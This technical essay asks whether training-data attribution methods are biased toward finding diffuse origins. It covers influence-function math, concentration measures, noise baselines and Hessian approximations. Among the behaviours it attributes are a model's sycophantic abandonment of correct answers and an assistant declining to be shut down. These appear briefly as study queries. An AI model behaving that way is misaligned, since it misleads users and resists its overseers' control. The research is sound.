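# Whether training-data attribution methods are biased toward finding diffuse origins

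## What a finding of diffuse origins says and which methods produce it

Training-data attribution estimates how a trained model's behaviour would differ if some of its training documents had been absent. The behaviour must be expressed as a number computed from the model, such as the log-probability of a particular response. This number is called the query. An attribution method gives every training document an influence score, which is positive if the document seems to have raised the query and negative if it seems to have lowered it. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, to choose what to filter before the next training run, and to learn whether an answer comes from a few memorised pages or from something more general.

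Origins are concentrated when a small share of the training documents carries most of the influence, and diffuse when the influence is spread over very many. Often no small set of influential documents is found. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report a diffuse case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied sycophancy in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then abandons the answer when the user objects. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, the rate of such reversals rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, a stage in which the model learns from some 260,000 pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Only 11 of those pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give in to a false objection in any of them. The researchers scored the pairs, deleted as many as 60,000 of the highest-scoring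 ones and retrained the model. Sycophancy barely changed, and they concluded that the signal is diffused across the dataset.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had the same problem with seven behaviors of a related model, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned on 25,000 documents, removed the 10% or 25% that each of several attribution methods ranked highest, and retrained. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing documents at random.

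A finding of diffuse origins could mean that the model learned a habit from documents throughout its training data, or that the methods missed a more specific cause. A control experiment by Rosser and Lee leaves both possibilities open. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice, which make a model trained on them misbehave broadly, with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed the 6,000 that each method ranked highest. EK-FAC, their most computationally intensive method, caught 70.8% of the bad documents, compared with 50.3% for a random draw and 97.3% for a language model that read the documents. Because EK-FAC missed about three in ten plainly bad documents on an easy test, its failure to find a source for subtler habits is weak evidence that no specific source exists. But the language-model judge also failed on most of the broad habits, so EK-FAC's weakness doesn't fully explain the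 failures.

A small influence per document does not show that influence is diffuse, because diffuseness depends on how the total is shared among documents. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) scored 5 million pretraining documents against factual and reasoning questions for two models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters. They reported that the models rely less on individual documents when reasoning, meaning that the documents' influence per unit of information in the answer was usually smaller. Yet for the 35-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked documents held a somewhat larger share of the positive influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. The researchers allow that noise may explain this, since the top document for the reasoning question where influence fell most steeply with rank was unrelated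 to the prompt.

### The quantity that the scores estimate

The true influence of a document z is a counterfactual, averaged over training runs:

influence(z) = E[ f(θ(D)) ] − E[ f(θ(D∖z)) ]

Here D is the full training set, D∖z is D without z, and θ(·) is the parameters that a training run produces from a dataset. The query is f, and E is the average over random seeds, which fix the initial weights and batch order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call this quantity mean influence in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call it expected influence in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*.

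The averaging matters because two training runs on identical data produce different models when their random seeds differ. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares how much a model's output varies when the seed changes with how much it varies when the model is retrained on a different random subset of the data. The median ratio of seed variance to subset variance was 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2. Deleting a single document has a far smaller effect than changing the subset, because two random subsets differ in many documents.

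Averaging over training runs discards information about how much predictions vary between runs. In a toy regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Such a point has little true influence in the sense used here, although the training outcome plainly depends on it.

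### Three families of method

Influence functions avoid retraining by calculus. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into modern machine learning from robust statistics. Instead of deleting a document, one imagines giving it slightly more weight in the training loss and works out where the minimum of the loss would move. Deletion then counts as a change of weight of −1/n, and multiplying by the query's gradient turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the query. The result is

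score(z) = (1/n) · g_q · H⁻¹ · g_z

where n is the number of training documents. g_q is the gradient of the query, the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. g_z is the document's loss gradient with the sign flipped, so that it points the way a training step on z would move the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

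The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. One document can shift the parameters only a little in directions where the loss curves steeply, but further in directions where it is flat. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss, which does not hold for neural networks, and the full matrix is far too large to compute for a language model. Practitioners therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer method used in Anthropic's 2023 influence study.

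Gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out:

score(z) = g_q · g_z, or score(z) = (g_q · g_z) / (|g_q| |g_z|)

The symbols are as before, and |g| is the length of a gradient. The dot product on the left estimates how far one small training step on z would move the query. The cosine on the right measures only how closely the gradients agree in direction. TracIn, a variant of the dot product, sums dot products over checkpoints saved during training. Blank and colleagues used a score similar to the cosine, with the model's internal activations in place of gradients.

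Omitting the Hessian can change whether a training example appears to help or hurt. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, though many actually hurt. On other problems, omitting the Hessian makes little difference. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, scored the same fine-tuning data with EK-FAC and with gradient cosines. Filtering on either set of scores gave similar results, with EK-FAC slightly ahead.

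The remaining family retrains the model with data left out and makes no assumption about curvature:

score(z) = (mean of f over runs with z) − (mean of f over runs without z)

Leave-one-out retraining compares runs on the full data with runs that omit only z. Scoring n documents this way takes at least n + 1 training runs, before any repetition over seeds. Downsampling, as Hammoudeh and Lowd call it, needs less compute because it trains each model on a random portion of the data, so every run gives some information about every document. Datamodels also use random subsets, but fit a regression that predicts the query from the list of included documents and use the fitted coefficients as scores. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) note in *TRAK* that an accurate fit may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

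Park and colleagues also introduced the usual metric for evaluating all these methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The evaluator draws random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and retrains the model on each. For each subset, the scores of its documents are added up to predict the retrained model's output on a query. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' actual outputs, averaged over many queries.

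A good LDS is therefore evidence that a method makes good predictions about random subsets, but not that its score distribution has the right shape. Adding the same constant to every document's score raises every prediction by the same amount, because the subsets are equal in size. The ranking of the subsets and the LDS don't change, but the top documents' share of total influence can fall sharply.

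### Why a result can look diffuse

One explanation is that the influence really is spread out. The bad-advice experiments of Paulo and colleagues come close to showing this directly. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, such as advice about careers, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The team ranked about 5,900 bad-advice examples by influence score, divided the ranking into tenths and trained on each tenth separately. Compared with training on a random tenth, the rate of harmful answers was about 20 percentage points lower for the lowest-scoring tenth and about 20 points higher for the highest, with a roughly gradual rise in between. The examples differed widely in influence, but no sharp break separated a few influential ones from the rest. Because this evidence comes from retrained models, it does not depend on assuming that the scores are accurate.

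The scores may also be wrong. A few documents may have caused the behaviour, while the method gave much of their credit to others or never ranked them near the top. Blank and colleagues' inference from their failed filter is open to this objection, because it holds only if the filter would have found a concentrated cause. They have a partial answer, since the same method, in its original publication, removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by deleting 30,000 preference pairs. They also trained on random draws from the data and found that about 75,000 pairs were enough to reach the full level of sycophancy. This is evidence against a cause made up of one or two irreplaceable pairs, but weaker evidence against one made up of a few hundred interchangeable pairs, since a large random draw would keep plenty of them.

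The remaining explanation is that the scores are right but one document is too small a unit to show a common source. In the preference data, much of the sycophancy came from pairs in which Qwen3-32B had written every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. Training on pairs built this way produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones. The common cause is which model wrote which response, but each pair contains only a trace of it, so even perfectly accurate scores per document would be roughly equal. Hammoudeh and Lowd also note that removing a coherent set of documents together often has a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time.

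All of this assumes that the scored documents included the cause. Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, and they think it possible but unlikely that the documents that matter for reasoning are so rare that the sample missed them. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven habits they studied already existed in the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone brought out most of these habits, which would be hard to explain if particular fine-tuning documents had taught them.

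### Additive and multiplicative error

When the scores are wrong, the direction of the mistake depends on its form. A simple way to write it is

score(z) = a(z) × influence(z) + b(z)

where b(z) is an additive error, a bit of false influence that even an irrelevant document receives, and a(z) is a multiplicative error, a factor that inflates some documents' scores and shrinks others'. An accurate method has a(z) = 1 and b(z) = 0 throughout.

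Random steps in the computation produce additive error. Two sources are variation between random seeds in retraining and the compression of gradients. Full gradients are too large to store, so many pipelines randomly project them onto a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) estimates that this adds noise of about 1/√d to a cosine similarity computed from d numbers. For d = 128 the noise is about 0.09, which was comparable to the signal in that paper's experiments.

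Such noise tends to make influence look diffuse, even when the noise is small. Suppose ten of 10,000 documents each have a true influence of 1, the rest have none, and every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The ten still rank at the top, but the other 9,990 scores average about 0.008 in absolute value and add up to about 80, so the ten account for only 11% of the total. If true influences are additive and there is no retraining noise, these scores would still reach an LDS of about 0.95 on random halves of the data.

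Multiplicative error usually comes from the gradients and the curvature. A document with a long gradient gets a large dot product with almost any query, and a poor Hessian approximation overstates some directions and understates others. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a small language model by reinforcement learning, and found that ranking the training steps by gradient length alone located the responsible data at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate. Although this ranking ignored the behaviour, it matched or beat the best method that used it in two of three training runs. Such error tends to make influence look more concentrated. Suppose 10,000 documents matter equally, and a method scores 100 of them ten times too high and the others at half their value. Those 100 then appear to hold 17% of the influence instead of 1%.

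Both tendencies can reverse. Random errors can make influence look more concentrated than it is. If 10,000 documents each have a true influence of 1, errors with a standard deviation of 1 make the top 1% appear to hold about 3% of the total instead of 1%. Multiplicative error spreads influence when it shrinks the scores of the most influential documents more than the rest. If ten of the documents have an influence of 100 and the other 9,990 have an influence of 1, the ten hold 9% of the total. If their gradients are also twenty times as long and the method divides by length, as the cosine does, their measured share drops to 0.5%. This case is plausible because Koh and Liang showed for logistic regression that examples the model fits badly have larger gradients and therefore more real influence. Dividing by gradient length can remove an artefact in one dataset and part of the real influence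 in another, so the direction of the bias has to be worked out for each method and each set of documents.

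## Measuring concentration and computing what noise alone would give

A researcher with a million influence scores has to reduce them to one or two numbers before calling an origin concentrated or diffuse. Researchers use four such numbers. Small errors in every document's score change some of them a lot and others very little, so the choice of number can determine whether the origin is called concentrated or diffuse.

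### Four measures of concentration

Top-share is the fraction of the attribution mass that the k highest-scoring documents hold. Attribution mass is the sum of the absolute values of all n scores, so with the scores s sorted from the largest down,

top-share(k) = (|s₁| + … + |s_k|) / (|s₁| + … + |s_n|)

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports this share for the top 10% of training examples. Other researchers discard the negative scores and sum only the positive ones. "The top 10%" can then mean a tenth of all documents or a tenth of those with positive scores, which is usually about half as many. Small errors barely affect the numerator, which has only k terms. The denominator includes an error from every document, and these errors accumulate because absolute values cannot cancel.

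The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income inequality. It compares every pair of documents:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ | |sᵢ| − |sⱼ| | / (2n Σᵢ |sᵢ|)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all documents have scores of the same size and approaches 1 when a single document has the entire score. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. One criterion is that adding people with no wealth to a population should make it more unequal. In attribution, this means that 100 equal contributors among 1,000 documents give a Gini of 0.9, while the same 100 among 1,000,000 documents give 0.9999. The coefficient therefore measures how unequal the scores are across a corpus, not how many documents contribute to a behaviour. Hurley and Rickard also wanted small values to carry more weight than large ones, so that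 the large ones would not dominate, but this is a drawback when most of the small values are errors.

The effective number of contributors does answer the question of how many:

effective number = (Σ |sᵢ|)² / Σ sᵢ²

The effective number of documents equals m when m documents contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, and adding documents with no influence leaves it unchanged. If one document has an influence of 10 and ninety have an influence of 1, it is about 53. Counting the documents with non-zero scores would not work, because an infinitesimal score counts as much as a large one. Hurley and Rickard call that count "completely inappropriate" for noisy data. The effective number is less crude, but small errors still inflate it because they add far more to the sum of the scores than to the sum of the squares.

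The tail exponent describes how fast the scores fall off among the highest-ranked documents. It assumes that above some cutoff x_min the scores follow a power law:

P(score > x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

Doubling the score halves the number of documents above it when a = 1 and cuts that number to an eighth when a = 3. A small exponent means a heavy tail, in which a few documents score far higher than the rest. The fit uses only the largest scores, so small errors on other documents do not affect it as long as the top scores are well above the rest. But the exponent does not measure how much of the total influence lies in the tail. Two queries can have the same exponent even if one has 5% of its influence in the tail and the other has 95%.

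### A concentrated cause with a little noise

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 documents each have a true influence of 1 on a query and the rest have none. An attribution method reports each document's true influence plus an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. This example is invented, and its figures do not come from a study.

This would be an excellent method by most standards. The largest of a million such errors is about 0.05, and the 100 real contributors have scores close to 1, so they fill the first 100 places in the ranking.

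Most of the attribution mass, however, comes from noise. A normal error has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations, which is 0.008 here. Over 999,900 documents, these errors add up to about 7,978, compared with 100 for the real contributors. The real contributors' share of the absolute mass is therefore 100/8,078, or 1.2%. Counting only positive scores removes half of the error mass and raises that share to 2.4%.

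The real contributors add 100 to the sum of squares, and the errors add almost exactly another 100, since 999,900 × 0.01² ≈ 100. The effective number of contributors is therefore 8,078² / 200, or about 326,000 instead of 100.

| Measure | True influences | Scores with noise | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of absolute mass, top 100 documents | 100% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| Share of positive mass, top 100 documents | 100% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
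| Share of positive mass, top 1% of documents | 100% | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| Effective number of contributors | 100 | 326,000 | 637,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.9999 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The last column shows the result of the same calculation when no document has any influence. The Gini coefficient is nearly useless here because it hardly differs between a perfectly concentrated cause and no cause at all. The share of the top 1% is not much better. The share of the top 100 is only 1.2%, but that is more than twenty times what noise would produce. A small top share can therefore be strong evidence of concentration when compared with the noise figure, provided it covers a narrow enough slice of the ranking.

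The tail exponent fails in a different way. Fitting a power law to the top 500 scores combines the 100 real contributors with the 400 largest errors. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of a is then about 1.4, which looks like an ordinary heavy tail even though neither group follows a power law. A plot would make the mistake obvious, since there are no scores between roughly 0.05 and 0.97.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) would not reveal the problem. The real contributors and the errors have equal sums of squares, so they account for equal shares of the variance in the predictions for random subsets. The correlation between those predictions and the true subset effects is therefore √(100/200), or 0.71. The LDS is a rank correlation and comes to about 0.69, assuming retraining adds no noise. Dagli and colleagues report an LDS of 0.16 to 0.18 for their method on language-model pretraining,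 the best of those they compared. An LDS of 0.69 would be outstanding by that standard, yet the method in the example overstates the number of contributors by a factor of more than 3,000.

Real rankings are much less accurate than the one in this invented example. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a test of whether influence functions surface training data with a known property, such as a particular grammatical construction. The functions did so in aggregate, but the proportion of correct documents in the top ten was 86% for "there is" sentences and only 30% for sentences testing what a reflexive pronoun refers to. In the invented example, errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.01 would fill nearly half of the top 100 places with irrelevant documents and reduce the real contributors' share of the absolute mass to 0.05%.

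### Published figures against a Gaussian baseline

The noise figure for a top-share is easy to compute. If every score is Gaussian noise of the same size, the highest-scoring fraction p of all documents holds

share of positive mass = exp(−z²/2)

where z is the number of standard deviations that a fraction p of normal draws exceeds. For the top 1%, z is 2.33 and the share is 6.7%. For the top 5% it is 26%, and for the top 10% it is 44%. The size of the noise and the number of documents both cancel out, so these percentages apply to any large corpus. None of the studies below reports such a baseline, and the comparisons with it are original calculations.

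The first large test of concentration was *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023), which used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million in earlier work. The paper's queries ranged from simple facts to a conversation in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down. On a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of the scanned sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query.

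The team had not known whether to expect a few dominant examples or an extremely diffuse pattern. In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse describes the result as "something kind of in between". Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) likewise says that a small fraction of the data makes up most of the influence but that the influence is "still diffuse". The "still diffuse" judgement is based on the absolute size of the scores, not on how the total influence is distributed across sequences. That absolute size depends on the Hessian approximation and its damping.

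All the top-1% shares exceed the 6.7% that Gaussian noise alone would give, but they don't establish how concentrated the real influence is. A share of 12% would result if noise supplied 94% of the positive mass and all the real influence lay within the top 1% of sequences. A share of 52% could also result if all the real influence lay there, with noise supplying about half of the mass. If the scores are accurate, however, the same shares mean that most of the influence lies outside the top 1% for many queries.

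Grosse and colleagues saw part of this difficulty. They call the top-share "a very crude measure" and suspect that it understates the concentration. In a footnote, they explain that some of the influence may behave like a random walk, with different sequences pushing a probability up and down and largely canceling out. Counting only the positive scores overstates this part of the influence, and they say they know of no good way to correct for it. The concern applies even to perfectly accurate scores, because real influences can cancel just as errors do.

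Errors can also make the top-share too high. The 6.7% baseline assumes every document has errors of the same size, but documents with large gradients tend to have larger errors. If no document has any influence, and the errors are ten times as large for 1% of the documents as for the others, the top 1% of scores hold about 13% of the positive mass. That is within the range Grosse and colleagues measured, so a share slightly above the simple baseline is weak evidence of real concentration.

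More recent top-shares are also closer to the noise baseline than they first appear. Ruis and colleagues found that the top 5% of positively scored documents held about 20% of the positive influence. Gaussian noise would give 14.7%, since 5% of the positive scores is only 2.5% of all scores. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces the formation of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in language models of up to 160 million parameters. Counting only positive scores, it reports that the top 10% of samples hold up to half of the influence. Noise would give 26% if this means a tenth of the positive samples and 44% if it means a tenth of all samples. The paper concludes from this distribution that a small subset of the data disproportionately drives the heads' formation.

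Retraining supports a more modest version of that conclusion, that the highest-scoring samples speed up the formation of induction heads but no small set of them is indispensable. When the researchers blocked the gradients of those samples, the heads formed later or more weakly, whereas blocking random samples made little difference. But the heads also kept developing when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the samples while they were forming.

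### What the tails add

The tails of these distributions are much harder to explain as Gaussian noise. Grosse and colleagues scanned over 5 million sequences with the 52-billion-parameter model and fitted several kinds of distribution to the top 500 scores. A power law fitted best for most queries, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reject it. The exponents they reported include 2.1 for a query about maximising paperclips, 2.28 for the refusal to be shut down and 2.57 for a query about water.

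The paper mixes two conventions, so comparing these exponents with others takes care. Its printed formula uses the exponent a defined above, which governs the proportion of scores exceeding x. It then states that the nth moment is infinite when the exponent is below n + 1, and that the standard deviation is infinite for the three queries just named. These statements are correct only for the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1, so the values of a are 1.1, 1.28 and 1.57.

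If an entire population follows a power law, the top fraction p holds p^(1−1/a) of the total. With a = 2.1, the top 1% would hold 9%, and with a = 1.1 they would hold 66%. A reader who used the formula as printed would therefore badly underestimate the share held by the largest scores.

Ruis and colleagues instead report the slope of log score against log rank for the top 500 of 5 million documents. This slope equals −1/a. Their average slopes lie between −0.32 and −0.38, so a is between about 2.6 and 3.1. These tails are lighter than the three above. For Gaussian noise, the top 500 of 5 million scores would have a slope of about −0.06, corresponding to an a of about 16. Such noise could supply much of the total mass in both studies, but it could not have produced the tails.

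Errors of very unequal size could make influence look more concentrated than it is. In the steepest ranking of Ruis and colleagues, with a slope of −0.45, the top document was an unrelated page about lunar eclipses. They connect such cases to earlier reports that influence functions on large models sometimes favour unrelated documents with large gradients. Grosse and colleagues found that sequences whose influence came from very few tokens also often looked irrelevant to the query. They left these sequences out of their displayed examples, using a cutoff that corresponds to an effective number of 2.25 tokens. Neither team could establish whether such documents are mistakes or genuine influences that humans fail to recognise. If they are mistakes, the measured tails are heavier than the real ones.

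### Correcting for noise with two sets of scores

Errors mostly cancel when their signs are kept. Scoring all the documents twice can therefore correct independent errors, provided the second set of errors is unrelated to the first.

Call the two sets s and s′. To estimate a top-share, rank the documents by s, then measure their mass with s′:

corrected top-share(k) = (sum of s′ over the top k by s) / (sum of s′ over all documents)

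Ranking documents with one set of scores and measuring them with another matters because a high rank is partly luck. If the scores are only noise and the same set is used for both steps, the top 1% of documents appear to hold 6.7% of the positive mass. In a fresh set of scores, the same documents add up to zero on average, because their earlier luck doesn't carry over.

The effective number needs a similar change. Signed sums replace the sums of absolute values, and products across the two sets replace the squares:

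corrected effective number = (Σ sᵢ)(Σ s′ᵢ) / Σ sᵢs′ᵢ

In the million-document example, each signed sum is about 100, with a standard error of 10, because a million independent errors of 0.01 combine to about 0.01 × √1,000,000. The sum of products is also about 100, because errors in the two sets are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so their products roughly cancel. The estimate is therefore 100 × 100 / 100, or about 100 contributors, with a standard error of about 14. The corrected share of the top 100 documents is about 100%, give or take 10 percentage points. Both estimates become unreliable when the signed sums are not clearly different from zero.

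The correlation between the two sets also indicates how noisy the scores are. In the example it is 0.5, because half of the variation in each set comes from real influence and half from error. The square root of this figure, 0.71, is the correlation between either set and the true influences. A researcher can therefore estimate a method's accuracy without knowing the true influences, as long as the errors in the two sets are independent.

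Whether the errors in two sets of attribution scores are independent depends on what changed between the two computations. Projecting the same gradients with two different random projections gives independent projection errors, but any peculiarity of the trained model remains in both sets. Training a second model with another random seed makes that part independent too, but takes much more compute.

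Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) show why the seed matters in *Small edits, large models*, a study of Wikipedia editing. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on 118 passages about animal welfare that volunteers had added to Wikipedia and 118 unrelated passages. They scored the passages with MAGIC, which traces influence back through every step of a training run, and repeated the procedure with five random training orders. In every run, the predicted effects of leaving out subsets of the data had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the actual effects.

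The broad result was also stable, since all ten of the top-scoring passages for animal-welfare questions came from the volunteers in every run. But the passages in the top ten changed between runs. One about a restaurant group's promise to phase out battery-cage eggs made the top ten in four of the five runs, and several others did in three. The researchers had used five seeds because a pilot on another experiment suggested that scores from a single seed can contain noise that such internal checks do not flag. Scores can be almost perfect for one training run and still differ from the true influence, which is an average over runs. Researchers can measure that difference by repeating the training.

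Comparing two different models is not a substitute for comparing two runs of the same model, because a low correlation between the two models' scores could come from noise or from real differences between the models. Ruis and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.02 between the scores of their 7- and 35-billion-parameter models on 36 shared prompts. They infer that the two models rely on very different documents, but very noisy scores would have produced the same figure.

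Two similar queries on one model are not independent either. For the larger model, the scores for two questions about the slope of a line, with different numbers, had a correlation of 0.89. Some of that correlation could come from shared error, since both calculations use the same document gradients and approximate Hessian. But error common to every query is unlikely to explain it, because control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly showed no such correlation.

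Errors that both sets share survive the correction and can push the estimate up or down. Suppose that in the million-document example every score is also too high by 0.01 in both sets. Each signed sum rises from about 100 to about 10,100, and the estimate rises from 100 contributors to 505,000. The LDS would not change, because it ignores constant offsets. If the two sets instead share random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the signed sums hardly change but the sum of products doubles, so the estimate drops to about 50. A biased Hessian approximation could cause both kinds of shared error, and recomputing the scores with the same approximation would not reveal them.

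The correction also fails when the true influences have mixed signs. If 500,000 documents each raise the query by 0.01 and another 500,000 each lower it by 0.01, all contribute equally, so the effective number is a million. But the signed sums are close to zero, and so is the corrected estimate. Scoring the documents twice does not solve this random-walk problem, which is the one in the footnote by Grosse and colleagues.

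A partial remedy is to take each document's sign from one set of scores and its size from the other. Each signed sum becomes the sum of s′ᵢ times the sign of sᵢ, or of sᵢ times the sign of s′ᵢ. If 50 of the 100 real contributors in the original example had an influence of −1 instead of 1, the estimate would again be about 100 contributors, because their scores are large enough to have the right signs.

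The remedy works poorly when individual influences are smaller than the errors, which is likely if the origin is truly diffuse. Suppose a million documents have influences of 0.001 or −0.001, in equal numbers, and the errors still have a standard deviation of 0.01. The first set gives the correct sign for only 54% of the documents, and the sums recover 8% of the real mass. The corrected effective number is about 6,300 instead of a million, so correcting for a bias toward diffuse origins can create a strong bias toward concentrated ones.

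## Checking the Hessian approximation in influence functions

Scoring the documents twice corrects random errors, but not errors common to both sets of scores. In influence functions, one likely source of common error is the easier-to-compute matrix that researchers substitute for the full Hessian. In a simple example below, the share held by ten documents ranges from 2% to 100%, depending on the substitute.

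### What each approximation discards

Researchers get from the Hessian to a matrix they can invert through a chain of simplifications.

The approximation begins by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix keeps the curvature that comes from the loss function but treats the model's outputs as linear in the parameters, which discards the curvature of the network itself. Unlike the Hessian of a partly trained network, it never has negative eigenvalues. The discarded part is small when the model fits its training data almost perfectly. Grosse and colleagues warn that a linearised network cannot represent learning in which several parameter matrices must change together, such as the formation of induction heads.

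The next simplification sets to zero every entry that links two layers, which leaves a separate block for each layer. This ignores cases where a change in one layer offsets a change in another.

K-FAC then builds each block from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. This is exact if inputs and gradients vary independently of each other across examples. For a single weight with input a and output gradient s, the true curvature is the average of a²s², but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s². Suppose a and s both equal 1 in the same ten of 1,000 documents and 0 in the rest. The true curvature is 0.01, but K-FAC's estimate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If a and s each equal 1 in 500 documents but overlap in only ten, the true curvature is still 0.01, but K-FAC's estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

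EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. It would correct both estimates if the weight lay along one of those directions, but it cannot correct the directions.

Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue, because dividing by a curvature close to zero would make the scores extremely large. Some researchers truncate instead, dropping every direction whose curvature is below a threshold.

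The last approximation in the chain replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which assumes equal curvature in all directions, so the score becomes the dot product of the query's gradient and the training sequence's gradient. Grosse and colleagues compared this with EK-FAC on an 810-million-parameter model, using 100,000 training sequences and the query in which an assistant refuses to be shut down. The top sequence under EK-FAC shared the phrase "as long as possible" with the query, while the top sequence under the dot product was a craft tutorial.

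Each of these matrices affects the score through the same formula:

score(z) = (1/n) Σₖ (g_q · uₖ)(g_z · uₖ) / (cₖ + λ)

Here uₖ is the kth eigenvector of the matrix, and its eigenvalue cₖ is the curvature in that direction. For the identity matrix, every cₖ is 1 and λ is 0. A direction can be flat because only a few documents have gradients along it. Since the formula divides by curvature, an error in such a direction can greatly change how much influence those few documents appear to have.

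### An example with ten contributors

In this invented example, each of 1,000 documents has a gradient of 1 in a common direction, and ten of them also have a gradient of 1 in a rare direction. The query's gradient is (1, 1). The exact matrix here is the average of the products of gradient entries, which some methods use to estimate curvature. Its diagonal entries are 1 for the common direction and 0.01 for the rare one. Both off-diagonal entries are 0.01, because only ten of the 1,000 documents have a gradient in both directions.

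With this matrix, the ten documents hold all the influence. Extra weight on any of the other 990 pushes the common parameter up, but the ten documents constrain the sum of the two parameters, so the rare parameter moves down by the same amount. The query depends only on the sum, so it does not change. Simpler matrices lose this compensation:

| Matrix | Score of each of the ten | Score of each of the 990 | Share of the ten |
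|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Off-diagonal entries dropped | 101 | 1 | 50.5% |
| The same, with damping of 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Identity | 2 | 1 | 2% |

The scores omit the factor 1/n, which does not affect shares. If the two directions belong to different layers, treating the layers separately drops the off-diagonal entries and halves the ten documents' share. Damping then raises the rare direction's curvature from 0.01 to 0.11 but the common direction's only from 1 to 1.1, so it removes most of what distinguished the ten documents.

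All four matrices would get a perfect linear datamodeling score (LDS) if effects were additive and retraining had no noise. Random subsets of equal size differ only in how many of the ten documents they contain. Each matrix gives the ten higher scores than the rest, so all four rank the subsets in the same order.

An approximation can also make influence look more concentrated than it is. If the query's gradient is (1, 0.01), the exact matrix gives every document a score of 1, so the ten documents hold 1% of the influence. If an approximation drops the off-diagonal entries and also underestimates the rare direction's curvature as 0.0001, the first K-FAC error worked out above, the ten documents score 101 each and appear to hold 50.5%. The opposite K-FAC error, which overestimates that curvature as 0.25 instead of 0.01, makes influence look more diffuse. For the original query, it cuts the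 ten documents' share from 50.5% to 4.8%.

### How much accuracy each approximation costs

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested the chain step by step on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained on 1,617 small images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times per setting, with 50 random seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. The LDS generally followed the order of the chain, with the exact Hessian doing as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix or slightly better, followed by separate blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The gaps narrowed as training approached convergence and widened in deeper networks.

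The researchers also measured how far each approximate inverse was from undoing multiplication by the true Hessian. They divided the total error between the Hessian and K-FAC into the part that each step added:

| Network and training | Gauss-Newton | Separate blocks | From blocks to EK-FAC | From EK-FAC to K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 10 epochs | 3.5% | 6.7% | 29.6% | 60.2% |
| 8 layers, 100 epochs | 2.6% | 12.6% | 26.8% | 58.1% |
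| 8 layers, 1,000 epochs | 0.04% | 8.3% | 50.7% | 41.0% |
| 4 layers, 100 epochs | 0.2% | 9.2% | 38.6% | 52.0% |
| 1 layer, 100 epochs | 0.1% | 6.6% | 28.5% | 64.8% |

K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues were usually the largest source of error, which is a reason to prefer EK-FAC. But the size of the matrix error did not predict the loss of accuracy. After 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the Gauss-Newton step added 3.5% of the error and caused 72% of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, treating layers separately added 8% of the error and caused 47% of the drop. According to the paper's abstract, K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the lost accuracy as well as most of the error, but in the paper's tables they never cause more than 46% of the drop in LDS.

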